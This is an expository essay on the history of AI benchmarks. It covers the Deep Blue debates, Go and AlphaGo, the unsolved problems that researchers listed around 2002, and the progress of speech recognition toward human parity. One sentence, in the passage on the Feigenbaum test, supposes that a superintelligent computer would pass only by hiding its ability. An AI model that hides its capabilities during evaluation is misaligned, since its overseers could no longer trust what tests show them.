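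They are a little too generous to Dreyfus. Shannon's calculation had already shown that working through every possibility was impractical, so the concession covered only a machine that nobody could build. Dreyfus predicted that the programs people could build would play crudely, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. Its designers did cut the definitions short, but deep search made up for much of what they left out. Dreyfus also told the television audience that everybody had known computers would eventually win at chess, but the experts on a 1984 panel described by the Computer History Museum could not agree on this.

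Dreyfus had not changed his position on the everyday world, though. His 1965 paper already separated games with explicit rules from a class of activities that included riddles, translation and the recognition of distorted patterns. He offered the activities in that class as milestones that no digital computer would reach. One of his examples was betting on horses, where a jockey's recent fight with the owner may matter, and nobody can list every such fact in advance.

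Dennett asked Dreyfus to name some tasks that would always be beyond Cog, a humanoid robot that Dennett was working on with colleagues at MIT, and to promise not to change his criteria later. Dreyfus replied that Cog would never understand natural language if it worked by applying rules to symbols, but he saw no reason why a machine that simulated the brain's neurons could not be intelligent. His prediction covered only machines that apply rules to symbols, so a neural network that understood language would not refute it.

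### Does it matter how the machine plays?

The best defence of Deep Blue came from Drew McDermott, who taught AI at Yale and had told his students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) agreed with the critics that the machine was not really intelligent, but only because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or pick one up, and it could not talk about the game it had just won. He rejected the more common argument that Deep Blue showed no intelligence at all because it searched blindly.

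McDermott argued that an explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, or it explains nothing. The steps in a human brain would look just as mechanical as Deep Blue's, but people are unaware of almost all of them. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 others they have studied. The right one comes to mind, and everyone calls this insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, people could watch it do so and would call it mechanical. McDermott concluded that saying Deep Blue does not think about chess is like saying an aeroplane does not fly because it does not flap its wings. He was willing to call the machine "a little bit" intelligent.

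Hofstadter had used the same comparison in 1996 to reach the opposite conclusion. He said a machine can play chess without thinking deeply, just as one can fly without flapping. The two men hardly disagreed about Deep Blue, but McDermott compared thinking to flying, which birds and aeroplanes do in different ways, while Hofstadter compared it to flapping, which is only one way to stay up. The comparison cannot settle which of them is right, because anyone can see whether an aeroplane is flying, but people disagree about what would show that a machine is thinking.

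Searle had already rejected this kind of defence when he spoke to the same reporter as Hofstadter in 1996. He compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator, which is better than people at sums, though nobody thinks that important. He said human intelligence requires consciousness, and Deep Blue did not worry about its next move. This was consistent with his Chinese room thought experiment from 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. It implies that no performance, in chess or anything else, is enough to show understanding, so Searle cannot be accused of raising his standard in response to Deep Blue.

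His other, weaker argument was that chess is mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. This is true, but neither Kasparov nor Deep Blue could calculate that move in most positions, so it does not explain how either of them played so well.

Dennett went further than McDermott. He told the NewsHour audience that performance is what counts, and that Deep Blue had certainly been capable of trying to trick Kasparov. In *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), he argued that Kasparov's brain was also a search engine, with excellent methods for ignoring unpromising moves. Deep Blue's designers had done much of its analysis in advance, but players, coaches and books had done the same for Kasparov. Dennett thought that crediting Kasparov's moves to intuition meant only that Kasparov did not know how he found them. He therefore saw no evidence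 that the two methods were very different.

In 1989, McCarthy considered the idea that people use brute force without being aware of it. He thought the blocked endgame from Berliner's thesis was some evidence against it, because people solve that endgame with a simple plan. A brain also doesn't have to search in order to compute. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, pointed to neural networks, which learn from examples how to respond to a situation without storing rules or cases. A grandmaster who sees the right move at once might be doing something similar.

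Even so, Dennett did not think Deep Blue especially important for AI. He told Dreyfus that computer chess was an offshoot from the most interesting work, largely for the reasons Dreyfus had given. Simon was the least reserved admirer, saying in 1996, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." He had expected a machine to succeed by being selective and admitted that he had not foreseen the role of brute force. But he argued that Deep Blue was selective too, since it discarded useless moves. This stretches the word "selective", because alpha-beta pruning discards a move only when it cannot affect the result of the search, while a human player ignores moves that might turn out to be good.

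### Kasparov's own view

Kasparov had a poor record as a forecaster. In January 1988, a journalist asked him whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he said, "No way," according to Scientific American (1990). Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. For a book of predictions published in 1996, Kasparov said a computer would beat him or another top player in 2010 at the earliest, and "maybe never", as a co-author of the book recalled in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007).

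In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov described a pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue in the first Philadelphia game as a wonderful and extremely human move, and as his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. His adviser Frederic Friedel explained Kasparov's standard on the NewsHour. If a player hidden behind a curtain made moves that showed planning and strategy, Kasparov thought it made no sense to call them intelligent if the curtain opened on a person and mere number crunching if it opened on a box.

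Deep Blue met that standard in 1997, and Kasparov's reactions varied. At the press conference after the last game, he said it was time for the machine to start playing "real chess" and guaranteed that he would tear it to pieces. Bunk's *What the History of AI Tells Us About its Future* repeats his later remark that at its best it had "played like a god". But in a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, he wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is, and he stressed how many positions it had to examine. He was now judging the machine by its inner workings. If Friedel reported him correctly in 1997, Kasparov is the clearest example of someone who changed the standard after a machine had met it.

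### Go as the next test

Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked in February 1996 what the next "arbitrary measure" would be now that computers had almost caught up in chess. He suggested playing Go, or filling in a tax return without provoking an audit. Go became the popular choice. In July 1997 The New York Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who thought it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go.

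Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. The first player can choose any of 361 points, whereas McCarthy put the number of moves in a chess position at about 40. Two moves by each side therefore give about 2.6 million sequences in chess and nearly 17 billion at the start of a Go game, so Deep Blue's method of examining nearly everything was hopeless for Go.

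McCarthy was already interested in Go as a problem for AI before Deep Blue won at chess. In 1989 he estimated that the best Go program was twenty levels below the world champion, while the best chess program was only three levels below Kasparov. He thought that a Go program would have to divide the board into groups of stones and analyse each separately, and that this would take totally different research from computer chess. In 2007 he was still calling Go programs' poor play a "scandalous weakness" of AI.

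In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat South Korea's Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. This was less than nineteen years after Hut had estimated it would take a hundred. McCarthy, who died in 2011, was right that Go needed different research, since AlphaGo relied on neural networks that had learned partly by playing against themselves. He was probably wrong that a program would need to divide the board. AlphaGo's designers gave it no separate procedure for this, and its networks assessed the whole position at once, though they may have learned to do something similar.

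In 2017 Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Live Science that researchers had little more to learn from board games. He explained that both players can see everything, which is rarely true of real-world problems. Searle had dismissed chess for the same reason in 1996. Poker does not have this limitation, because players cannot see one another's cards, but in 2017 a program called Libratus beat some of the best human players in a 20-day tournament.

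## Which problems did researchers call unsolved in 2002, and in what order of difficulty?

No general poll of AI researchers from around 2002 seems to exist, so any ranking of the problems must come from lists that individual researchers published. Those researchers mostly expected hearing, speaking and seeing to be easier for machines than reading and understanding. Several thought common sense was what machines lacked most.

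The surviving polls had other aims. According to an overview by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, Donald Michie published the earliest by far in 1973, and almost all its participants expected human-level machines to be more than twenty years away. Most later polls questioned people outside AI, enthusiasts for human-level AI, or whoever was at hand. Speech researchers' views are better documented. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reports two surveys at a speech recognition workshop. The 1997 survey asked attendees when twelve possible future events would happen, and the 2003 survey asked about twenty. But because the events were all in speech technology, the answers cannot show whether speech was harder than vision.

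The best evidence is the fiftieth-anniversary issue of the *Journal of the ACM*, a computer science journal, published in January 2003. dblp's *Journal of the ACM, Volume 50, 2003* lists fifteen essays in the issue about the future of computer science, with topics ranging from quantum algorithms to program verification. Five of the contributors, including McCarthy, set out problems in AI. All five had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, so they were not typical researchers, and none was known mainly for work on neural networks.

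The longest of these essays, *What Next?* by the database researcher Jim Gray (1999), began as a lecture, so its opinions are a few years older than the issue. An earlier list, *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence* (Selman, Brooks and colleagues, 1996), came from a panel at the main American AI conference. The panelists looked for problems that researchers had a good chance of solving within five to ten years. Bart Selman, the moderator, used Deep Blue as an example of how a concrete challenge can focus research, even though it had just lost to Kasparov in Philadelphia. He admitted that many researchers might not like Deep Blue's lesson that brute force could work better than cleverer forms of search.

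### Hearing, speaking and seeing

Gray set out twelve goals and wanted each to be simple to state, difficult, useful, testable and reachable in steps. Three of them were to hear as well as a native speaker, to speak as well as a native speaker, and to see as well as a person. Seeing included recognising actions such as a horse running or a man smiling. All three seemed to him easier than reading and understanding as well as a person, but still very difficult.

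Gray was most encouraged by speech recognition. With a good microphone and a trained speaker, programs recognised about 95 per cent of words, and he estimated that the error rate was falling by about 10 per cent a year. At that pace, it would halve in six to seven years. But his goal was less testable than he hoped, because he did not specify whether the machine had to follow a stranger in a noisy room, as a native speaker can, or only take dictation in a quiet office.

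Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, was less satisfied with existing methods than Gray, who saw steady progress and did not ask for a change of method. On Selman and colleagues' 1996 panel, Brooks pointed out that every competitive speech system used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce sounds with certain probabilities. These systems made too many errors, needed some restriction on the subject, and often worked badly with a different microphone. Brooks doubted that people understand speech this way and challenged the field to build a system on very different principles.

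McCarthy described the limits of speech, language and vision programs on a public question-and-answer page that he revised over the years. He deposited one version in a preprint archive in February 1998. The passages on these three subjects are word for word the same in the April 2000 edition and in *Applications of AI* (2007), part of a later edition, so they were almost certainly current in 2002. They are good evidence of what he thought that year, but weak evidence of what he thought in 2007, because he may not have updated them.

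The researchers named different obstacles to computer vision. McCarthy thought programs needed better ways to represent a three-dimensional world. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems (programs that hold specialists' knowledge of one subject), thought they lacked breadth of knowledge. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he judged computer vision excellent when somebody could specify the context and the objects in the scene beforehand. Some programs could even exceed human sight because their cameras detected wavelengths people cannot see, but they could not handle scenes in general.

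Lampson (2003), in *Getting Computers to Understand*, set a task that depended on vision: reducing road deaths to roughly zero without making road transport less convenient. Better roads could not achieve this, because there are too many roads and most of them often have dogs or children on them, and trains cannot reach most of the places that cars do. Cars would therefore have to drive themselves, at least in emergencies. Butler Lampson, a computer systems designer at Microsoft, considered this an almost pure computer science problem, since sensors were already much better than a person's senses and computers could easily control the brakes and steering. The hard parts were interpreting the scene quickly enough, modelling roads and the things that stray onto them, and dealing with uncertainty, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step into the street. The software also had to be extremely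 dependable, although a car, unlike an aeroplane, can usually stop.

As Lampson's task shows, the phrase "see as well as a person" could cover tasks that require different levels of accuracy. A program that names the objects in a photograph can be useful even if it is wrong one time in ten, but that error rate would be unacceptable for detecting pedestrians while driving.

### Reading and answering questions

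Gray thought that matching people at reading and understanding looked as hard as passing the Turing test, and so did matching them at thinking and writing. In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Gray proposed the World Memex as a simpler and more useful goal. It was named after the Memex, a desk imagined in 1945 by the American engineer Vannevar Bush that would store a billion books and the links between them. Gray's version would have to answer questions about a body of text and summarise it as precisely and quickly as a human expert in the field.

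He suggested reaching this goal in stages. A program would first read a textbook and answer the questions at the end as well as a good college student. It would then do the same for a much larger body of text, such as the journals of computer science, an encyclopedia or the whole internet. Sound recordings would come next, followed by pictures and films. The World Memex amounts to open question answering when its text is the internet. Search engines in 1999 could find pages and display their opening sentences, but they did very little analysis or summarising.

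The textbook problem came from Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University, who included it in his own anniversary essay, *Three Open Problems in AI*. The other two problems were repairing a robot after watching a person do it and writing an encyclopedia article on demand. A textbook chapter contains most of what a student needs to answer its questions, and the answers are usually known. An encyclopedia writer has to find sources, judge which ones to trust and decide what matters, and there is no answer key for checking the result. The repair task also requires sight, skilled movement and learning from a demonstration. Reddy was known for his work on speech recognition, but he did not include it among the three.

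Gray expected translation to follow from understanding, so he did not make it a separate goal. He thought a system that passed the Turing test in English would probably have a rich internal representation of what it knew. If someone then taught it Mandarin, it could attach the new language to a similar representation and translate faithfully between the two. He allowed there might be a more direct route to good translation, but could not see one. To show the state of the art, he had the Babelfish website translate "Please pass the Turing Test" into French and back, which produced "Please pass the test of Turing".

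### What "AI-complete" means

Gray called the World Memex "probably AI Complete". Researchers call a problem AI Complete if they think it needs human-level intelligence, so that solving it would in effect solve every other problem in AI.

Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with NP-complete problems. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, whether or not it can find one quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast procedure can convert every other problem in NP into it, so a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of NP.

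Translation shows why researchers thought something similar might hold in AI. In the sentence "She took the pen out of the box because it was leaking", "it" probably means the pen. A translator working into French has to decide, because *stylo* (pen) is masculine and *boîte* (box) is feminine. Grammar allows either reading, so the translator has to know that pens leak. Other sentences depend on facts about medicine, cooking or jealousy, so a perfect translator might need to know nearly everything an educated person knows.

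The analogy with NP-completeness is weak. Computer scientists have proved that particular problems are NP-complete by showing how to convert other problems into them. Claims that a task is AI-complete usually rest on examples like the one about the pen, which show that some cases of the task need wide knowledge but not that all useful performance does. Roman Yampolskiy later proposed a formal definition, under which a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and an efficient procedure can convert every AI problem into it. The Turing test comes closest to meeting this definition, since a judge can put almost any problem into words. It is much less clear how to convert a problem in robot repair, for example, into a question about a body of text.

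Gray used "AI complete" loosely, defining it, partly as a joke, as "even harder than NP complete". He applied it to the World Memex, which he also thought was probably simpler than passing the Turing test. These opinions are compatible if "complete" means only that the problems are equally hard in principle, since one NP-complete problem can still take far more work than another. But if solving the World Memex gave researchers everything they needed to pass the Turing test, it would not be a much easier intermediate goal.

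### Depth or breadth?

Gray adopted a version of the Turing test in which a judge questions the players for five minutes, and the machine passes if it fools the judge at least 30 per cent of the time. He expected a machine to pass within fifty years, or by about 2049. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass by 2029.

Gray's optimism came from comparing computers with brains. By his estimates, a human brain stores at most 10^14 bytes and performs about 10^14 operations a second, roughly thirty times as many as the biggest computers of 1999. He joked that intelligence should therefore appear in supercomputers "any day now". But he did not expect existing software to pass the test within ten years, and he called for something quite different. McCarthy thought even the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only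 people had known how to program them.

Feigenbaum liked the Turing test but thought it judged too many abilities at once. A machine as good as Einstein at inventing physical theories would fail if it handled ordinary language badly. He therefore proposed a test of depth of reasoning and named it the Feigenbaum test.

The organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, one member of the US national academies competes with the computer and another acts as judge, without knowing which is which. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The organisers can repeat the game with different pairs of scientists, and can restrict the conversation to the field's jargon to avoid testing everyday language. The computer passes if the judge in at least one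 field cannot reliably pick out the human.

The machine has to pass in only one of three fields, which makes the test considerably easier. If each judge has a 90 per cent chance of identifying the machine reliably, and the contests are independent, the machine still has a 27 per cent chance of passing. Feigenbaum observed that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to distinguish from the scientist, because it would offer theories that no human had reached. It would therefore fail the test unless it hid its ability. He guessed that, with a serious effort, such computers might have results to publish in the journal's hundredth anniversary issue, around 2053.

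Feigenbaum considered depth more manageable than breadth because computer scientists had mastered reasoning much better than they had mastered knowledge. His test still needs a great deal of knowledge, but only about a few fields that the builders know in advance, while a Turing test can cover any subject. This reconciles his view with the main lesson he drew from expert systems, that knowledge matters far more than reasoning. From his Stanford office he could see both the mathematics department and the medical school, and if he fell ill he would want his colleagues to take him to the doctors, although the mathematicians were more powerful reasoners.

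Expert systems gave Feigenbaum some reason for confidence. People had built tens of thousands of them, and NATO had used one in its air operations centre during the Bosnian campaign. But McCarthy's example of MYCIN suggests that depth and breadth are harder to separate. MYCIN, a 1974 program, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood better than medical students or practising doctors, as long as its users respected its limits. It had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, hospitals, death or events happening in time. McCarthy concluded that expert systems were useful only because the people who used them had common sense. A judge in the Feigenbaum test could easily ask a question that required a concept the program lacked.

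### Problems designed to avoid common sense

Feigenbaum restricted his test to jargon, which removed some of the need for everyday knowledge. Others did the same more explicitly. Lampson's second problem was automatic programming: a computer would write a program from its specification as well as a team of programmers could. He assumed that professionals would write the specification precisely, so the computer would not need common sense. Even so, he considered it too hard as stated, and suggested limiting the subject, letting programmers give hints, or accepting programs that ran ten times slower.

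Gray wanted an automatic programmer that would discuss a design with the customer, ask about exceptions and missing details, and replace the whole programming staff with no loss of quality or speed. He thought 45 years of research on automatic programming had made programmers perhaps ten times as productive, but he wanted a factor of a thousand.

Nils Nilsson of Stanford made a similar concession when he proposed an office robot to the panel run by Selman and colleagues. The robot would run errands in an ordinary building, using the lifts and carrying books and parcels. It had to perform, or learn to perform, any task people could reasonably expect of a robot with its sensors and arms, and keep working for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson allowed it some lapses in common sense as long as it learned from its mistakes, and expected people to put up with its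 limited grasp of language. He still thought it would have to plan and learn tasks its programmers had not foreseen.

### The lists compared

The table covers the main problems from the anniversary issue, the 1996 panel and McCarthy's public page. The dates for the panel are five to ten years after it met.

| Who | Problem | Test | Date expected | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Hear, speak and see | Match a native speaker, or a person's sight | — | — |
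| Gray | World Memex | Answer and summarise as well as an expert in the field | — | Organising information automatically |
| Gray | Turing test | Fool the judge 30% of the time | By about 2049 | Programs do not form new concepts |
| Feigenbaum | Reason like an elite scientist | Pass as an academy member in one field of three | "Ultraintelligent" results by about 2053 | Building a large knowledge base |
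| Feigenbaum | Learn a field by reading | Need people for at most 10% of the new knowledge | — | Learning symbolic concepts |
| Reddy | Textbook questions; robot repair; encyclopedia articles | Perform the task | — | — |
| Lampson | Cars that do not kill people | No road deaths, no loss of convenience | — | Fast vision, uncertainty |
| Lampson | Automatic programming | Match a team of programmers | — | Combining separate parts of a program |
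| McCarthy | Human-level AI | Achieve goals in the world as well as people | Unpredictable | Common sense, missing ideas |
| Nilsson, in Selman and colleagues | Office robot | Work for a year without reprogramming | 2001–2006 | Unforeseen tasks |
| Mitchell, in Selman and colleagues | Learn language from the web | — | 2001–2006 | Imperfect training examples |

Nobody ranked all of these problems, but the comparisons people made are consistent. Gray considered hearing, speaking and seeing easier than fully understanding text, textbook questions easier than the World Memex, and the World Memex easier than the Turing test. Feigenbaum considered his own test easier than a full Turing test, and treated college-level knowledge as a stage on the way to it. From easiest to hardest, the resulting order is the senses, textbook questions, expert-level work in a chosen field, and unrestricted conversation.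 The order of the first two is the least certain, because Gray compared the senses with reading as well as a human does, which is a higher standard than passing a college exercise. Self-driving cars and office robots have no clear place in the order.

Few people offered dates. Lampson expected vision, speech and robots to become important applications from about 2010, but he gave no year for safe cars. He also found the next twenty years much harder to predict than he had in 1972.

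### Where would common sense come from?

McCarthy considered common sense the area in which AI was farthest from human level, although researchers had worked on it since the 1950s. In undated slides, he wrote that a human-level machine would need to know, for instance, that dogs are flexible three-dimensional objects with a certain feel and smell, and to take in new information without a person redesigning it. In a lecture abstract that the University of Toronto published, he wrote that an intelligent system has to reason about objects that are only approximately defined and take account of new facts as they become relevant. He thought both biological and logic-based approaches to AI faced this problem.

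Feigenbaum made much the same diagnosis. Linguists had superb models of grammar, but programs lagged in attaching real-world meanings to words and drawing conclusions from them. When a program failed to understand a text, computational linguists usually said it lacked knowledge of the subject.

The most determined attempt to supply that knowledge by hand was Cyc, a project led by Douglas Lenat. Its staff, many of them graduates in subjects such as philosophy and religion, wrote down common-sense facts one at a time in a form a program could reason with. Feigenbaum thought a machine would need this kind of knowledge to pass the Turing test. McCarthy described the collection as large but spotty.

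Programs could acquire knowledge much faster by reading than by having people type in facts, but reading seemed to require the knowledge it was supposed to provide. McCarthy noted that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much from text. Feigenbaum proposed that people first encode a beginner's knowledge of one field by hand, using an elementary textbook, and that a program then read the next textbook and add to what it had. People could clarify difficult sentences and correct misunderstandings, as long as they contributed no more than a tenth of the changes. This would make building a knowledge base about ten times faster.

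Feigenbaum also hoped to extract a much larger knowledge base from the web. Under the Semantic Web plan, authors would label the meaning of their pages in a standard format, and programs would collect the labels and combine them for people to edit. He thought it would be clear within ten years whether this could work. He expected little help from the machine learning of the day, which had turned from symbolic concepts to statistics. He judged that it had contributed essentially nothing to large knowledge bases.

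Tom Mitchell, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon, had been more hopeful about learning from data. He told the panel run by Selman and colleagues that the web's links already provided hundreds of millions of examples of what phrases mean. If a link reads "my recent publications", the page it opens shows what the phrase refers to. The examples far outnumbered the words in the language, which he put at fewer than 100,000, though they were not the ones a researcher would have chosen. Unlike the labels of the Semantic Web, they required no extra work, because people had made the links for their own reasons. Mitchell also wanted programs to read the web and turn it into a symbolic knowledge base, much as Feigenbaum did.

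McCarthy believed logical and biological approaches should both succeed eventually, but thought "both racers seem to be walking". A few people expected to reach human-level AI by writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast collections of facts, but according to McCarthy, most researchers thought it needed new fundamental ideas. He had doubts about learning systems, including neural networks, because a program can learn only what it can represent, and he thought almost all the learning systems of the time could represent very little.

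## How did machines come to recognise speech and images?

Machines learned to recognise speech and images from very large numbers of examples, using neural networks that gradually replaced hand-designed parts. In 2002, speech recognisers relied on hand-compiled pronunciation dictionaries, and most vision programs measured image features that people had chosen. In 2015, programs passed a human score for naming the objects in photographs. By 2021, the best speech system made about as many errors as careful human transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations. Both comparisons depend a good deal on how researchers measured human performance.

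### Speech recognition in 2002

Researchers measure a speech recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words in its transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "We can pick you up at the station on Friday" and the machine writes "We can pick up at this station on a Friday". It has left out "you", replaced "the" with "this" and inserted "a". Three errors in ten spoken words make a word error rate of 30 per cent, although eight of the ten words are right. Enough inserted words can push the rate above 100 per cent. The measure also weights all words equally, so dropping "not" counts the same as dropping "the".

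Gray's figure of 95 per cent of words correct is for dictation by someone who had trained the program on their own voice, and it means a word error rate of at least 5 per cent.

Conversation was much harder. People hesitate, correct themselves and run their words together, and a telephone line carries only a narrow range of frequencies. Most research used Switchboard, a collection of more than 2,900 telephone conversations in which about 550 Americans talked to strangers about set topics. A 1993 attempt got about 78 per cent of the words wrong, though its developers were mainly trying to identify speakers and topics. By 1995 a good system had an error rate of 43 per cent, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015).

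In April 2002 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested the leading speech recognition systems. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists broadcast news, telephone conversations and meetings as the kinds of English speech tested. A Cambridge University system did best on the telephone conversations, with an error rate of 23.9 per cent. Hain, Woodland and colleagues (2003) report in *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* that the rate was 19.8 per cent for calls from the original Switchboard collection, 24.3 per cent for a later collection and 27.0 per cent for mobile phones. The system needed more than five hours to transcribe a minute of speech. A version limited to ten minutes of computing per minute of speech had an error rate of 27.2 per cent.

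### How the 2002 system worked

The Cambridge system had four main parts: acoustic features, hidden Markov models, a pronunciation dictionary and a language model.

The system obtained the acoustic features by cutting the sound into short overlapping slices, starting a new one every hundredth of a second. In its basic form, it reduced each slice to 39 numbers. Thirteen described the energy of the sound and the shape of its frequency spectrum, and the other 26 described how the first 13 were changing. The system also stretched or compressed the frequency scale for each speaker to allow for differences in vocal tract length, which usually removed about a tenth of the errors.

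A hidden Markov model, with its chain of unseen states, either stays in the same state or moves to the next after each slice of sound. For example, the word "cat" has three sounds, and a typical model gives each sound three states, for its beginning, middle and end. If the word lasts half a second, the model has to spread 50 slices over nine states. A state that repeats with probability 0.8 lasts five slices on average, but it can last longer if the speaker drags out the vowel. The probability of one path through the states is the product, over all the slices, of

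P(this state | previous state) × P(this slice | this state).

The Cambridge team calculated the second term with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped curves. They used about 6,000 states with 28 curves each, because a sound changes depending on the sounds around it.

The dictionary listed the sounds that make up each of about 54,000 words. Its core came from another laboratory's 1993 dictionary, and the Cambridge team added new words and corrections by hand. The language model estimated the probability of each word given the three words before it. The team built it by counting word sequences in about 6 million words of transcribed telephone calls and 204 million words of broadcast news.

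To transcribe a sound X, the system looked for the word sequence W with the highest value of P(X | W) × P(W). The hidden Markov models and the dictionary supplied the first factor, and the language model the second. If "bought two tickets" and "bought to tickets" fit the sound equally well, but the language model made the first phrase a thousand times as probable, the system would write "two".

Such a dictionary allows about 2 × 10^47 ten-word sequences, so the system, like a chess program, had to abandon most possibilities early. It worked in six passes. The first produced a rough transcript that helped the system adjust to the speaker, and later passes applied slower but more accurate models to the remaining possibilities. The last pass combined the outputs of six versions of the system, which reduced the error rate from 25.4 per cent for the best single version to 23.9 per cent.

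Very little of this required the machine to understand what people were saying. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell recommended that speech systems draw on six levels of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning. Huang, Baker and Reddy recall in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014) that people expected the higher levels to need breakthroughs in AI. Linguists objected that no natural language is a Markov process. Huang and colleagues answer that a Markov model only has to be a useful approximation, and that it turned out to be one at every level. Rodney Brooks was therefore right in 1996 that these systems did not work the way people do, but this did not show that they had reached their limit.

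### How neural networks replaced the parts

Progress on Switchboard did stall in the mid-2000s, when error rates levelled off at around 15 per cent, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017). The rates fell again after researchers replaced the Gaussian mixtures with neural networks.

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on examples with known answers. In the new systems, the network took in several slices of sound at once and estimated the probability of each hidden Markov state. The states, the dictionary and the language model stayed the same, so speech researchers could keep the techniques they had developed over decades.

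*Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) dates the idea to more than twenty years earlier, but Gaussian mixtures had remained standard. By about 2010 researchers had much more transcribed speech, faster computers and networks with many more layers. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) reports a direct comparison on Switchboard calls, in which a deep network reduced the error rate from 23.6 to 17.0 per cent. Deep networks also beat shallow ones with the same number of weights, as long as their layers were wide enough, so the gain did not come from size alone. Four research groups that had obtained such results published a joint overview, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), and the approach soon became standard.

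The language model changed next. A model that counts four-word sequences cannot capture the influence of any word before those four, whereas a recurrent neural network carries forward information from the whole sentence so far. In Microsoft's 2016 system, adding recurrent networks to the sequence counts reduced the error rate from 7.3 to 5.8 per cent.

Other researchers trained one network to turn sound directly into text, an approach they called end-to-end training. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) used no pronunciation dictionary or even the concept of a phoneme, the basic unit of sound in a language. Its error rate was 16.0 per cent on the whole of NIST's test from 2000, which includes calls between friends and relatives as well as calls between strangers. Its successor, *Deep Speech 2* (2015), recognised both English and Mandarin, and its developers needed "essentially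 no expert knowledge of the languages".

End-to-end networks eventually overtook the older design on Switchboard too. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) trained networks at IBM on 2,000 hours of calls to write text in fragments of words. One network with no separate language model had an error rate of 4.7 per cent, and four networks combined with separate language models reached 4.3 per cent. As in the 2002 design, the networks still received frequency measurements that engineers had chosen.

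| Year | System | Word error rate, calls between strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Cambridge, Gaussian mixtures | 19.3% |
| Mid-2000s | Best systems | About 15% |
| 2015 | IBM, several neural networks | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft, neural acoustic and language models | 5.8% |
| 2017 | Microsoft, improved version | 5.1% |
| 2021 | IBM, end-to-end networks | 4.3% |

IBM also ran its systems on the recordings from April 2002, which gives the cleanest measure of progress since then. The error rate fell from 23.9 per cent in 2002 to 8.3 per cent in 2017 and 6.3 per cent in 2021. This is an average fall of about 7 per cent a year, slower than the 10 per cent that Gray observed in the 1990s. The machines also became much faster, and the 2021 combination could transcribe a minute of speech in about 24 seconds on a single graphics processor.

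### Did machines match human transcribers?

In October 2016 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached "human parity" on telephone speech. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, used NIST's test from 2000. Half of the test is Switchboard calls between strangers, and the other half is CallHome calls between friends and relatives about anything they like.

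Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4 per cent, but the only source for it was a "personal communication", so Xiong and colleagues measured it themselves. Microsoft sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the researchers included the test without comment. One transcriber typed each recording and another corrected the result. On conversations between strangers, the professionals had an error rate of 5.9 per cent and the machine 5.8. On conversations between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.3 and 11.0 per cent. The strangers' half of the test has about 21,400 words, so a tenth of a percentage point is only about 21 words. The difference was not statistically significant, but the machine did not have to be better than the professionals to support a claim of parity.

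IBM disputed the claim five months later with a more careful test of human transcribers. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three experienced transcribers work through the same test and a fourth check the results. All four knew the transcription rules and listened to the recordings several times. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1 per cent on conversations between strangers and 6.8 per cent on those between friends and relatives. IBM picked this person after scoring all three, which slightly overstates human accuracy, but the average of the three was still only 5.3 and 7.4 per cent. IBM's machine, at 5.5 and 10.3 per cent, was close to human level on strangers but far from it on friends and relatives.

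| Measurement | Humans, strangers | Machine, strangers | Humans, friends and relatives | Machine, friends and relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2016 | 5.9% | 5.8% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| IBM, 2017 | 5.1% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| IBM, 2021, using the 2017 human figures | 5.1% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

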